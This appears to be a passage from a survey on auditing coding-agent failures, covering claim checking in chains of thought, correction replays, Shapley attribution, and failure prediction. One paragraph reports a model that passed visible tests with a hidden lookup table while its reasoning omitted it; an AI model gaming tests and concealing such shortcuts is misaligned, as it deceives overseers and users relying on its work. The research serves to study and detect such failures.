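GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, read the agent's chain of thought at every step and extracted the smallest claims that someone could check separately. It had the task statement and the recent observations, but not the reference patch or the test results, so that it could not pick out claims with hindsight. It also had to support each claim with an exact quotation. Plans, open questions and statements about the agent's own edits did not count as claims. This produced 76,537 claims, or 191 per run, from 18.5% of the reasoning text.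 Two of the researchers checked 2,149 claims and accepted 93.3%.

A second agent, built on the same model, then checked each claim in a fresh copy of the original repository. It could read the code, run tests and consult the libraries' documentation, and it had to cite evidence for any claim that it supported or refuted. It supported 81.8% of the claims, refuted 11.2% and could not decide on the rest. The researchers confirmed 773 of 896 refutations, or 86.3%, which gives an estimated share of faulty claims of

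$$11.2\%\times 0.863\approx 9.6\%.$$

The true share is probably higher, because they did not look for false claims that the agent had missed.

Of the confirmed errors, 53.3% misstated what a real function, file or setting does, and only 11.3% referred to the wrong thing or to something that does not exist. Checking that every name in the reasoning exists would therefore miss most of the errors.

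The number of faulty claims in a run does little to predict whether it passed, since nearly all passing runs contained some. The two runs with the most, 128 each, both passed. Failed runs contained more faulty claims on average (25.2 compared with 17.9), mainly because they contained more claims of every kind. To limit the influence of task difficulty, Wang and colleagues looked at the 38 tasks that only some models solved. On these, the error rate was 1.9 percentage points higher in failed runs, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.0, so the difference could be due to chance.

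### From false claims to defects

For each failed run, the researchers started from the corrective patch and searched the whole chain of thought for false claims related to the defects the patch repaired. They called a claim *key* if correcting it would have given the agent a chance to avoid a defect. They found 182 key claims in 127 failed runs, and 80 of these runs contained only one.

| What the claim is about | Share of all claims | Share refuted | Key claims |
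|---|---|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% | 69 |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 61 |
| Whether a planned fix would work | 22.0% | 14.7% | 50 |
| Where the code falls short of the task | 2.3% | – | 2 |

Agents seldom misread the requirements, but such misreadings made up a third of the key claims. In a task on the forum software NodeBB, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It wrote "Probably exact" when reasoning about whether these tags were case-sensitive. NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`.

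The checking agent refuted 150 of the 182 key claims, but it also refuted many more claims that were not key. An investigator using such a checker therefore needs a way to rank its findings. Wang and colleagues suggest asking whether the final patch still relies on a refuted claim and whether the coding agent later revised it.

They then tested the key claims with their corrections before submission, first one at a time. Then, in a separate replay for each run, they tested all of that run's key claims together.

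| Model | Failed runs | Runs with a key claim | Key claims | Defect fixed after correcting one claim | Passed after correcting one claim | Runs that passed after correcting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57 | 44 | 61 | 47 (77.0%) | 8 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36 | 24 | 34 | 34 (100%) | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56 | 32 | 47 | 41 (87.2%) | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39 | 27 | 40 | 40 (100%) | 3 | 3 |
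| Total | 188 | 127 | 182 | 162 (89.0%) | 21 (11.5%) | 22 (11.7%) |

One success came from a task on the automation tool Ansible. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reasoning relied on the mistaken premise that whenever a check for a firewall rule fails, the code must also check whether the rule's chain exists. Only user-defined chains need that second check. After the premise was corrected, the agent skipped the extra check for built-in chains, and the patch passed.

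In about half of the 20 replays without a repair, the agent did not change the faulty code. In the others, it applied the correction incorrectly. For example, when the researchers told Qwen3.6 that an object in Open Library has a `dict()` method but no `to_dict()` method, it replaced the call with `dict(obj)`, which is a different operation and also wrong.

### Why most repaired patches still failed

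The agents fixed the linked defect in 162 replays, but only 21 replays passed, partly because the tests did not check the repaired behaviour. In 129 of the 162 cases, the new patch passed no more tests than the old one. For the NodeBB defect, for example, no test tried a reserved tag in capitals.

This also changes what the figure of 127 runs means. The corrective patches had to satisfy the task statement as well as the tests, so they repaired some defects that the tests never exposed. A claim behind such a defect counts as key under the study's definition even though it did not cause the fail verdict. The study therefore found that two-thirds of the failing patches contained a defect related to a false claim, but not that false claims caused two-thirds of the failures.

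Many patches also had other defects. On average, the repairs linked to key claims made up only 40.1% of the changed lines in the corrective patches for these 127 runs. Among the 80 runs with a single key claim, correcting that claim led to a repair in 71, but only 12 of the 80 passed. So in at least 59 runs, the agent repaired the only defect that the researchers had linked to a false claim and still failed. Some of the remaining failures may not be the agent's fault, because some SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

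An auditor can therefore often identify a key claim as the cause of a particular defect. But correcting all the key claims was enough to change the verdict of the whole run in only 22 of 188 cases.

### What the corrections show about cause

Wang and colleagues conclude that the key claims "do not merely co-occur with the defects; they cause them". Their main evidence is that the revisions were small and were made in the places the correction indicated. The median revision changed 13 lines, compared with 101 for the original patches. The agents were therefore probably acting on the correction, not just rewriting their code.

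Correcting the agent's false belief after it has written the patch can't show that the belief caused the defect, because the same information could lead to a repair even if the agent had never held a false belief. In the Open Library run where the agent forgot to add a function to its new module, for instance, telling it that the function was missing would probably have led to a repair, although it had made no false claim about the function.

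The two newer models made the repair every time, while the older DeepSeek-V3.2 made it 77.0% of the time. The newer models are probably better at carrying out a correction. This is more plausible than false beliefs having caused every linked defect in the newer models but only about three-quarters of those in DeepSeek-V3.2.

The researchers also describe no replay in which the agent received either an irrelevant correction or only a request to revise the patch. Some agents might have found the defect simply because they had another chance to look. The researchers who identified a claim also judged whether the new patch repaired the defect linked to that claim, and they report no agreement figure for either task.

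A bare request is an easy control to add. FeedbackEval, a benchmark of 394 Python tasks described in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), includes a generic repair request as one of its four kinds of feedback. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, ran both missing controls on two real bugs. A model first revised its own code for ten rounds without seeing the hidden tests. It then continued from that point with different kinds of feedback, in five independent runs per bug. The figures below show the average share of hidden tests the code passed.

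| Feedback | Bug in python-humanize | Bug in python-pathspec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Generic | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Mismatched | 13.7% | 40.0% |
| Error report only | 46.9% | 52.0% |
| Explanation of the root cause | – | 100% |

Generic feedback changed the code but didn't improve it. Wu and colleagues chose these bugs partly because the model had stopped improving on its own and partly because targeted feedback produced an informative contrast, so other bugs might show smaller differences. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) reports a compatible result from a placebo-controlled test on small code models, where generic diagnostic advice was no substitute for evidence from running the code. Bare requests would therefore probably account for only a small part of the 89.0%. That would establish what the agents responded to in the replay, but not why they wrote the defect.

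To test the belief itself, an investigator has to intervene before the agent writes the faulty code. One way is to cut the chain of thought immediately before the false claim, let the agent continue many times, and compare how often the defect appears with and without the claim. If it appears in 16 of 20 continuations with the claim and 3 of 20 without it, the claim probably contributed. If the counts are 16 and 15, the claim was probably just an explanation. Cutting earlier could introduce other differences before the claim that affect both the claim and the code. As with other corrections, the investigator should judge the continuations by whether they have the defect, not by the verdict. This may require a test written for that defect, since the patches may have different designs.

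If the model makes the same claim every time, the investigator has to supply an alternative. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replacing one of an agent's thoughts with a contradictory one and rerunning everything after it. The results of *Thought Branches* suggest caution with this method, because a model may ignore a thought it would not have written.

### Defects that the reasoning does not mention

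In 61 of the 188 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found no false claim directly linked to a defect. Some of these defects arose during editing, such as the missing function in Open Library and the miscounted lines in Navidrome's patch file. Agents also sometimes act against their own reasoning. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Bouzenia and Pradel found such mismatches in only 0.5% to 4.8% of the steps of three coding agents, but the mismatches correlated strongly with failure. This correlation does not show that the mismatches caused the failures.

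A model can also leave a deliberate shortcut out of its reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small Gemma model rewarded for passing visible tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it often solved a task with a lookup table of the expected answers, while its chain of thought contained only generic remarks about debugging. The code passed the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. Changes to the training made the model mention the table more often but did not necessarily stop it from using one.

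Other influences are spread too thinly across the reasoning to find in a single sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A misleading comment in a repository could affect an agent in the same way. To test for this, the investigator would have to remove the comment and rerun the agent, since correcting any one sentence of the reasoning might change very little.

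For defects like these, it is better to start from the patch. Wang and colleagues propose tracing each hunk to the reasoning that motivated it, and each conclusion in the reasoning to the patch. A reviewer who found a hunk with no explanation would have caught an undisclosed edit, such as the lookup table. The missing function would show up as a conclusion with no matching hunk. Wang and colleagues had not tested the idea.

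### Models whose reasoning is hidden

All these methods need the original chain of thought, which the developers of commercial models usually hide. That is why Wang and colleagues studied only open-weight models. Even an investigator who had the text might not be able to edit it. Han and colleagues report that closed models often use integrity checks, such as signatures, that make their reasoning difficult to alter. When Han and colleagues put the flawed reasoning in an ordinary message instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

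The investigator can still resample or correct whole steps. They can also correct the agent before submission, since this only requires an ordinary user message, but they have to guess from the patch which fact the agent got wrong. If the agent then repairs the defect, this shows that the fact was useful, but not whether the agent had believed otherwise.

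## Dividing responsibility among several steps or agents

Resampling and correction change one step at a time. If two steps caused a failure together, these tests can make each step look mostly responsible, or make neither look responsible at all. An investigator has to test the steps in combination to divide the responsibility between them.

### Two errors that only cause a failure together

The patch with eight hunks caused such a failure. The test crashed only because the patch removed both checks for empty input, one in a function and one in its caller. Suppose the agent removed one check at step 20 and the other at step 40. When it redraws either step, it removes that check again 30% of the time, regardless of what happened at the other step. The investigator can *hold* a step, which means forcing its recorded action, or let the agent redraw it.

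| Steps held | Chance that the test fails |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only step 20 | 0.3 |
| Only step 40 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

Together, the two recorded actions raised the chance of failure from 0.09 to 1, an increase of 0.91. Redrawing either step while keeping the other fixed lowers the chance from 1 to 0.3, so each step has an effect of 0.7. These separate effects add up to 1.4, more than the combined effect of 0.91.

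Measuring the drop in the pass rate at each step, as in the resampling experiments, avoids the double counting, but the results depend on the order of the steps. The chance of failure rises from 0.09 to 0.3 at step 20 and from 0.3 to 1 at step 40, so step 20 receives 0.21 and step 40 receives 0.7. The two removals were equally necessary, but if the agent had made them in the opposite order, each would have received the other's share.

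### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the investigator could hold the steps. With two steps there are two orders. Holding step 20 first adds 0.21 to the chance of failure, and holding it second adds 0.7, so its share is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.21+0.7)=0.455.$$

Step 40 has the same share, and the two add up to 0.91. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the same average over two orders to divide a reward between two cooperating agents. For any number of contributors, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HiveMind*, give the standard formula:

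$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

For a coding run, *N* is the set of *n* steps, *S* is a group of steps that excludes step *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the chance of failure when the steps in *S* are held fixed and the others are redrawn. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the steps in which exactly the steps in *S* come before step *i*. The shares add up to the total effect, and a step that never changes the outcome gets a share of zero.

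Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on an artificial model with the same probabilities and a third step that has no effect. The tool estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about zero for the third step. The shares added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. The tool's single-step estimates for the same run added up to more than the total. The test shows that the calculation works when the errors are independent and the answer is known, but it provides little evidence about real coding runs.

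Testing steps separately can also fail to identify any responsible step. In the variant of the Redis run with a wrong default value, the misplaced check and the wrong default were each enough to fail the run, so correcting only one would not have made it pass. If the agent independently repeats each error in 30% of redraws, the chance of failure when neither step is held fixed is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

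| Measure, for each step | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of redrawing it with the other step held | 0.70 | 0 |
| Effect of holding it with the other step redrawn | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.245 |
| Total effect of both steps | 0.91 | 0.49 |

### Sampling the orders

A run of 70 steps has 2⁷⁰ possible groups of held steps, or about 10²¹, so nobody can test them all. Shah's tool samples the orders instead:

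1. Put the steps in a random order.
2. Start with every step free to change, then hold one more at a time in that order.
3. For each group, run several continuations and record how many fail. The change from the previous group is the contribution of the newly held step.
4. Repeat with the reverse order, then with new random orders, and average each step's contributions.

The reverse order balances the first because a step held early in one is held late in the other. In the two-step example, an order and its reverse cover every possible order.

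The tool measures a group again each time it comes up. Reusing the first result would save money, but one lucky set of continuations would count many times and the confidence intervals would be too narrow. Shah also avoids the common shortcut of abandoning an order once the remaining steps seem to add little, because doing so can skip a decisive late step.

The method needs many continuations even with sampling. One order of 70 steps passes through 71 groups, so at 20 continuations per group it takes about 1,400, and 100 orders take about 140,000. A shortlist of five suspect steps forms only 32 groups and takes 640 continuations, compared with 100 for testing the five steps separately. The tool accepts a budget and stops when it is used up.

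In some systems, the investigator can rule out many groups of agents in advance. Xia and colleagues studied seven agents that trade stocks. Three analysts write reports, three other agents turn these into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader makes the decision. A group can only produce a trade if it contains the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 groups. The method gives the others a value of zero and reuses agents' outputs across groups. It used over 80% fewer model calls than the full calculation and gave similar shares.

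This saving would be harder to achieve for a coding run. The trading team runs without the agents outside the group, but a coding agent resamples the steps outside the group instead of skipping them, so almost every group can produce a patch. Reusing outputs also hides some of the randomness that Shah's repeated measurements are meant to capture.

### Holding a step after the code has changed

A held step, like the pinned steps used to measure a direct effect, may not fit the code once the agent has redrawn an earlier step. Suppose the agent originally moved the calling code into a new file at step 20, but leaves it in place in the redraw. The recorded edit at step 40 then refers to a file that doesn't exist, so the tool returns an error. The continuation shows how the agent reacts to that error instead of what removing the check does.

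There is no neutral way to handle continuations in which an old edit no longer fits the new code. If the investigator discards them, only redraws that resemble the original run remain. If a language model adapts the old edit, the investigator holds fixed the model's interpretation of the step, which may differ from what the agent would have done. When the edits in question survive into the final patch, dividing responsibility among its hunks is simpler. For the two removed checks, four test runs are enough, and each hunk gets a share of one half. But these shares don't measure the responsibility of the decisions that led to the edits.

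The results of tools raise the same problem. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, study how one kind of error leads to another. A language model repairs an early error, and the replay generates the later reasoning again but keeps every tool output as recorded. Another model then judges whether the later error is still there. For an early error *A* and a later error *B*, the effect is the average fall in how often *B* appears:

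$$\Delta(A\to B)=\mathbb{E}\big[X_B-X_B^{\text{cf}}\big],$$

where $X_B$ is 1 if *B* is present in the original run and $X_B^{\text{cf}}$ is 1 if it is still present after the repair. In one benchmark, for example, repairing actions that did not match the agent's reasoning made agents stop too early less often. In such a case, an equal split between the two errors would be misleading, since repairing the first one often removes both.

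Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their replays don't rerun tools, so they capture only the influence that passes through the agent's reasoning. This is a large omission for coding, because a corrected agent would still see the test results for its old code. The links they found helped judges identify the kinds of error in a run much more than the errors' locations. On coding runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in naming both the kind and the location was 2.0% with the links and 1.4% without them.

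*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* (2024) divides an action's effect into a part that passes through agents' later actions and a part that passes through changes in the environment. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the first part among the agents. In a coding run, the first part of an edit's effect would come through the later decisions it led to, and the second through the changed files themselves.

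### CAM: which documents a team of agents depends on

In some systems, several agents pass plans, designs and code along a fixed sequence. Every run produces the same kinds of document, which makes combinations of them easier to test. MetaGPT, for example, gives its agents roles from a software company, such as product manager, architect and engineer. Lyu and colleagues used it to develop CAM, which measures how much the final code depends on each part of these documents.

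CAM divides the documents into 12 features in four categories: specification, analysis, design and dependencies. Agents may revise a document several times, so CAM uses only the final version. This prevents loops in which two features influence each other.

CAM starts from problems that the team solved and looks for errors that would have broken the solution. A language model rewrites a feature so that it contains a realistic mistake but still fits the rest of the document. The system then runs again with the altered text. The researchers inspected 100 of these rewrites and judged 99 coherent and realistic.

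The search for harmful errors works as follows:

1. Alter each feature alone. If the code now fails, record the feature as important.
2. If the code still passes, note which other features changed in meaning. These form the *influence set* of the altered feature.
3. Test pairs, then larger combinations of up to five features, beginning with those likely to influence the most other features.
4. Skip any combination that contains one already known to cause a failure.
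5. If altering a combination leaves the code correct, also skip combinations of the same size within its influence set.
6. Move to the next size after ten combinations in a row without a new failure, and stop after 100 runs per problem.

The fifth rule saves many runs, but it can miss failures. It assumes that if a feature changed as a side effect, any failure it could cause would already have appeared. But a later agent may have rewritten that feature correctly, and a deliberate error in it could still break the code.

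The importance of a feature *f* is its *feature responsibility*:

$$FR(f)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\;\sum_{S\in S_p,\,f\in S}\frac{1}{|S|^2}.$$

Here *P* is the set of problems, and $S_p$ contains the smallest combinations of features whose alteration made the code for problem *p* fail. A feature adds 1 if altering it alone breaks the code, each member of a pair adds 1/4, and each member of a group of three adds 1/9. A pair that breaks the code only when altered together therefore adds 1/2 in total, half as much as a single feature that does so alone. These scores are for ranking features and, unlike Shapley values, do not add up to the total effect. Features acting alone contributed 81.6% of the total score.

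Lyu and colleagues ran CAM with three language models on four benchmarks, for a total of 12 settings. HumanEval and MBPP contain short functions, CodeContest has competition problems, and CoderEval has tasks from real GitHub projects.

| Feature | Category | Settings in which it ranked in the top five | Share of its harmful combinations in which it acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Specification | 12 | 97.1% |
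| Data structures | Design | 12 | 53.9% |
| Implementation approach | Design | 10 | 65.7% |
| Language of the documentation | Specification | 10 | 25.1% |
| Programming language | Specification | 8 | 21.2% |
| Requirement analysis | Analysis | 3 | 34.0% |
| Comparison with similar problems | Analysis | 3 | 28.2% |
| Required packages | Dependencies | 2 | 46.2% |
| Four others | Analysis, dependencies | 0 | 55.9% to 74.3% |

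The ranking also depended on the model. On CoderEval, the problem statement mattered most with GPT-4o-mini, but data structures ranked above it with DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen. The researchers took this as a sign that the code-trained models produce better designs, so they gave the design work to DeepSeek-Coder and left the rest to GPT-4o-mini. On new problems, this mixed team beat both single-model teams on three of four benchmarks. The largest relative gain was 7.3% on CodeContest, where the share of problems solved rose only from 11.8% to 12.6%.

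Feature importance also varied by benchmark. It was spread fairly evenly on the difficult CodeContest problems, while a few features dominated on the easier benchmarks. Dependencies mattered more on CoderEval, where the code relies on outside libraries. CAM gave broadly similar rankings with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and with Self-Collaboration, a different team of agents, although logic analysis was more important for Self-Collaboration.

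Two experienced programmers also ranked the features without seeing CAM's results. The rankings agreed well, with Kendall correlations of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. Analyzing one setting took about 25 million tokens and 8 to 12 hours.

### Using the CAM ranking to repair and simplify

To test whether the ranking helps with repairs, Lyu and colleagues took 18 failed problems from each setting, 216 in all. They added detail and explanations to the three highest-ranked features, then let the system finish. The code passed in 73.6% of cases in the version published at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2026 (73.3% in an earlier version). Improving three random features repaired 27.8%, the three earliest 36.6%, and the three longest 39.4%.

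Luck and a second attempt therefore explain only part of the 73.6%. But the result doesn't show that the three features were at fault. CAM derives one ranking per setting from solved problems, so every failure in a setting received improvements to the same three features. The problem statement is usually among them, and a clearer statement can help a later agent avoid a mistake that started elsewhere. The experiment identifies good places to intervene in this system, but an auditor who wants the cause of a particular failure still has to examine that run.

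The researchers also removed the lowest-ranked features to save tokens. The largest saving without a loss came from removing six features with GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval, which cut the tokens in the intermediate documents by 45.1% and raised the pass rate by 2.5%. But removing six features lowered the pass rate in eight of the 12 settings, and the researchers recommend removing only two to four, which saved up to 33.6%. The earlier version of the paper advertised savings of up to 66.8% with performance maintained. That figure comes from removing eight features with Qwen on MBPP, where the pass rate fell by 5.1%. Removing the same number with Qwen on CoderEval lowered it by 23.1%. Even moderate pruning did harm on CodeContest, where removing four features lowered the pass rate by 9% to 18%, depending on the model. (All these changes are relative to the original pass rate.)

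### FLKR: shares without labels or replays

CAM ranks the features of a whole system, whereas FLKR, the method in *Failure Localization in Multi-Agent Code Generation via Knowledge-Guided and Transferable Reasoning* (Geng, Gu and colleagues, 2026), divides responsibility for a single failure among the agents. FLKR needs no labelled examples or reruns.

FLKR first converts each agent's contribution into an embedding. It also retrieves five known strategies for the programming problem, each with a code outline and an explanation, and embeds them as well. It then measures how far each agent departs from the closest strategy and from the agents next to it in the workflow. A small neural network turns these measurements and the agent's embedding into a score $s_i$, and the agent's share is

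$$r_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

A problem can have more than one correct solution. Comparing an agent with several strategies helps avoid blaming it just for choosing an unusual but valid algorithm.

The researchers trained FLKR on 2,520 unlabelled failures of MetaGPT on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. Training fits the shares to the agents' measured departures, so it requires no human judgement. The researchers compared FLKR's answers with experts' labels on 142 other failures and on 70 broader software tasks, such as small games and data dashboards. The table gives the proportion of failures in which each method ranked the responsible agent first.

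| Test cases | FLKR | Best method that prompts a language model |
|---|---|---|
| General failures | 78% | 35% |
| Failures with unusual but valid strategies | 62% | 25% |
| Broader software tasks | 76% | 30% |

Geng and colleagues also measured how closely each method's full set of shares matched the experts', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the general failures, FLKR scored 0.89 and the best prompting method scored 0.78. That prompting method named the wrong agent in about two-thirds of these cases, so a fairly high score does not mean that a method correctly identified the agent most responsible.

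FLKR's shares measure how unusual each agent's work looks, not how changing that work would affect the result. The researchers used the shares to guide repairs by GPT-4 on 80 failures, and ran the resulting code on the tests. Six annotators gave the suggestions a score of 4.3 out of 5 for correctness, higher than for the prompting methods. But a successful repair does not show that the named agent caused the failure, since GPT-4 may have fixed a mistake made elsewhere. The shares also always add up to 1, so if a broken test caused the failure, FLKR would still divide all the blame among the agents. Its answers are best used as a shortlist, which the investigator can test by correcting the suspected agent's output and letting the later agents continue.

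### What a share means for choosing a fix

Knowing that two steps are each 50% responsible doesn't tell the investigator whether both need fixing or how much fixing one would reduce failures. Each of the two removed checks has half of the total effect, and restoring either one prevents the crash. The misplaced Redis check and the wrong default also have equal shares, but correcting only one of them leaves the run failing. The investigator should therefore report the failure rate for each combination along with the shares. For two steps, these are the four rates in the first table of this section.

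Like resampling, shares based on redraws miss errors that the agent always repeats. Suppose the agent removes the first check in every redraw and the second in only 30%. Holding step 20 then changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero, and step 40 gets the entire effect of 0.7. Yet correcting step 20 would have prevented the crash. A team that wants to improve the agent would probably correct this error first, because it will recur in other runs.

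CAM measures how much damage an error does but not how often agents make it. For example, the language of the documentation ranked in the top five in 10 of the 12 settings, but agents may rarely choose the wrong one. To estimate how many failures a fix would prevent, a developer also needs to know how common the error is in ordinary runs.

Shares of responsibility can depend on how the investigator divides the run into units. Suppose a crash requires three missing checks, the agent removed two of them in one step and the third in another, and it never repeats a removal when that decision is resampled. If the units are steps, each step receives half of the responsibility, but if the units are single removals, each removal receives a third, so the step with two removals receives two-thirds. Shares should therefore be compared only between analyses that use the same units.

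## Learning about causes from many runs without replaying them

An investigator who cannot restore a run may still have the transcripts and pass-or-fail results of hundreds of others. These records show how failing runs differ from passing ones, but task difficulty and model ability can produce most of the differences. Comparing repeated runs of one model on one task removes both confounders, though some causal questions still need an intervention.

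### Why failed runs look longer

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the agent, failed runs averaged 14% to 112% more steps than successful ones. Task difficulty could explain this, because every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that only some agents solved, the relationship reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

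Comparing runs within a task removes the effect of task difficulty but not of agent ability, because the runs come from different agents. Stronger agents solve more tasks, and if they also check their work more, they will take more steps. Neither comparison shows whether extra steps help.

The same problem affects the finding that agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing and other checks solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.50), as did agents that waited longer before their first edit (0.68). Each agent's habits hardly changed with the size of the required patch. The agent based on Claude 3 Opus, for example, started editing at once on every task. Each correlation is therefore based on only 19 agents, whose models also differ in ability. One of them solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing. Making a weak agent test more might still help, but these records can't establish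 that.

### A score that never looks at the run

Many tools try to predict from the first part of a run whether it will fail. Their developers usually report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the share of pairs, each with one failed and one successful run, in which the tool gives the failed run the higher risk score. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1.

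Shi and Assunção give a toy example in which easy and hard tasks are equally common, and a model solves easy ones 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time. A score based only on whether the task is hard gets a high AUROC, because 90% of the failed runs are on hard tasks and 90% of the successful runs are on easy ones.

| Failed run | Successful run | Share of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
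| Hard task | Easy task | 0.81 | 1 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 0.09 | ½ |
| Easy task | Easy task | 0.09 | ½ |
| Easy task | Hard task | 0.01 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90, but it is only 0.50 among runs of the same task, because those runs always tie. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two real Django tasks. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten, and a score based only on the task again reached 0.90.

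Shi and Assunção then examined 3,492 real runs, 994 of them failures, by seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task once using the mini-swe-agent scaffold. Most of the predictors used words associated with failure, either in the last eight steps or in the whole run so far. They received neither the task statement nor the model's name. For comparison, a difficulty score was the share of 16 other models that failed the task, and a model score was the model's failure rate on other tasks. The table covers the 2,840 runs still in progress after 20 steps.

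| Score | All pairs | Pairs on the same task | Same task, weaker model failed | Same task, stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Difficulty and model | 0.929 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.317 |
| Predictor, last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Predictor, whole run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

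Of the 494,109 pairs, 99.66% compare runs on different tasks, so the first column mostly measures how well a score tracks task difficulty. In the last two columns, the predictors did better than chance when the weaker model had failed and worse than chance when the stronger one had, which suggests that they had partly learned to identify the model. A predictor that responded to what happened in the run should beat chance in both cases.

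In all 18 versions tested, adding a predictor to the difficulty and model scores produced a change in AUROC over all pairs that was statistically equivalent to zero. For the predictor that read the whole run so far, the change was −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.003 to 0. Transcripts may still contain evidence about causes, because the predictors were simple and saw only unfinished runs, whereas an auditor has the complete transcript and the failing test.

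### When another model solves the task

If one model fails a task and another solves it, an auditor might blame the first model. But the second model may have succeeded only because it was another attempt. Suppose model A solves every task with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. At least one of them succeeds with probability

$$1-0.3\times0.4=0.88,$$

which looks like a large gain over A alone. Yet running A twice gives 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

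In Shi and Assunção's data, the best model solved 76.8% of the tasks, and 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven models. This 10-point gap was no larger than in simulations where the models ranked in the same order on every task. Some models are occasionally better at particular tasks. In the pilot with repeated runs, the researchers looked for tasks on which the weaker of two models did better in one half of the runs. The advantage reappeared in the other half 44% of the time, compared with 19% expected by chance, but on only about 15 of the 522 tasks.

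### Repeating the same task with the same model

An investigator needs repeated runs of the same model on the same task to tell a bad run from a task the model can't solve. In their pilot, Shi and Assunção traced 53% of the variance in outcomes to task difficulty, 42% to differences between runs, and 4.6% to particular models doing better on particular tasks. The pilot used old Llama models, and newer agents seem steadier. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 runs by four combinations of model and scaffold and found that 71% to 82% of the variance lay between tasks, which leaves 18% to 29% for what happened in individual runs.

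Only tasks with both passing and failing runs are useful for comparing the two. On *ScienceIDE*, a benchmark built from scientific software, *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports both outcomes within three attempts for 28.0% of the combinations of model and task. More attempts reveal more such tasks. If an agent passes with probability *q*, the chance of seeing both outcomes in *r* runs is

$$1-q^r-(1-q)^r.$$

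If an agent solves a task with probability *q* = 0.1 on each run, it has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in three runs and a 57% chance in eight. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. The agent may still be able to solve some of these tasks, because with *q* = 0.1 it would fail all eight runs 43% of the time.

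### Comparing runs within a task

The next remedy is to calculate the AUROC separately for each task and average the results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use

$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_u S_uF_uA_u}{\sum_u S_uF_u},$$

where *u* is one model on one task, $S_u$ and $F_u$ are its numbers of successful and failed runs, and $A_u$ is the AUROC among those runs. A combination with only one outcome has no pairs and drops out.

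Their predictor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two steps to 0.65 after twenty for three older Llama models, but stayed at about 0.50 for a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. On a benchmark with 17 models, the AUROC was highest for the weakest model, at 0.83, and was only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a small language model to predict failure from the first 20,000 tokens of a run, and its AUROC was also 0.50. By that point, 88% of the runs in their main collection had executed a test and a third had edited code.

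Differences in task difficulty can also make a remedy look better than it is. Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate stopping an agent and restarting it when its predicted chance of success was low. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, this solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same share of runs at random. Almost all of the gain came from not restarting the agent on easy tasks. Choosing which attempts to stop within a task contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points. Letting every run continue worked better than either kind of restart.

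### Conditional logit

A *conditional logit* compares runs within a task while taking several features into account at once. Suppose that the chance of failure of run *i* on task *t* is

$$P(\text{fail})=\frac{e^{d_t+b x_i}}{1+e^{d_t+b x_i}},$$

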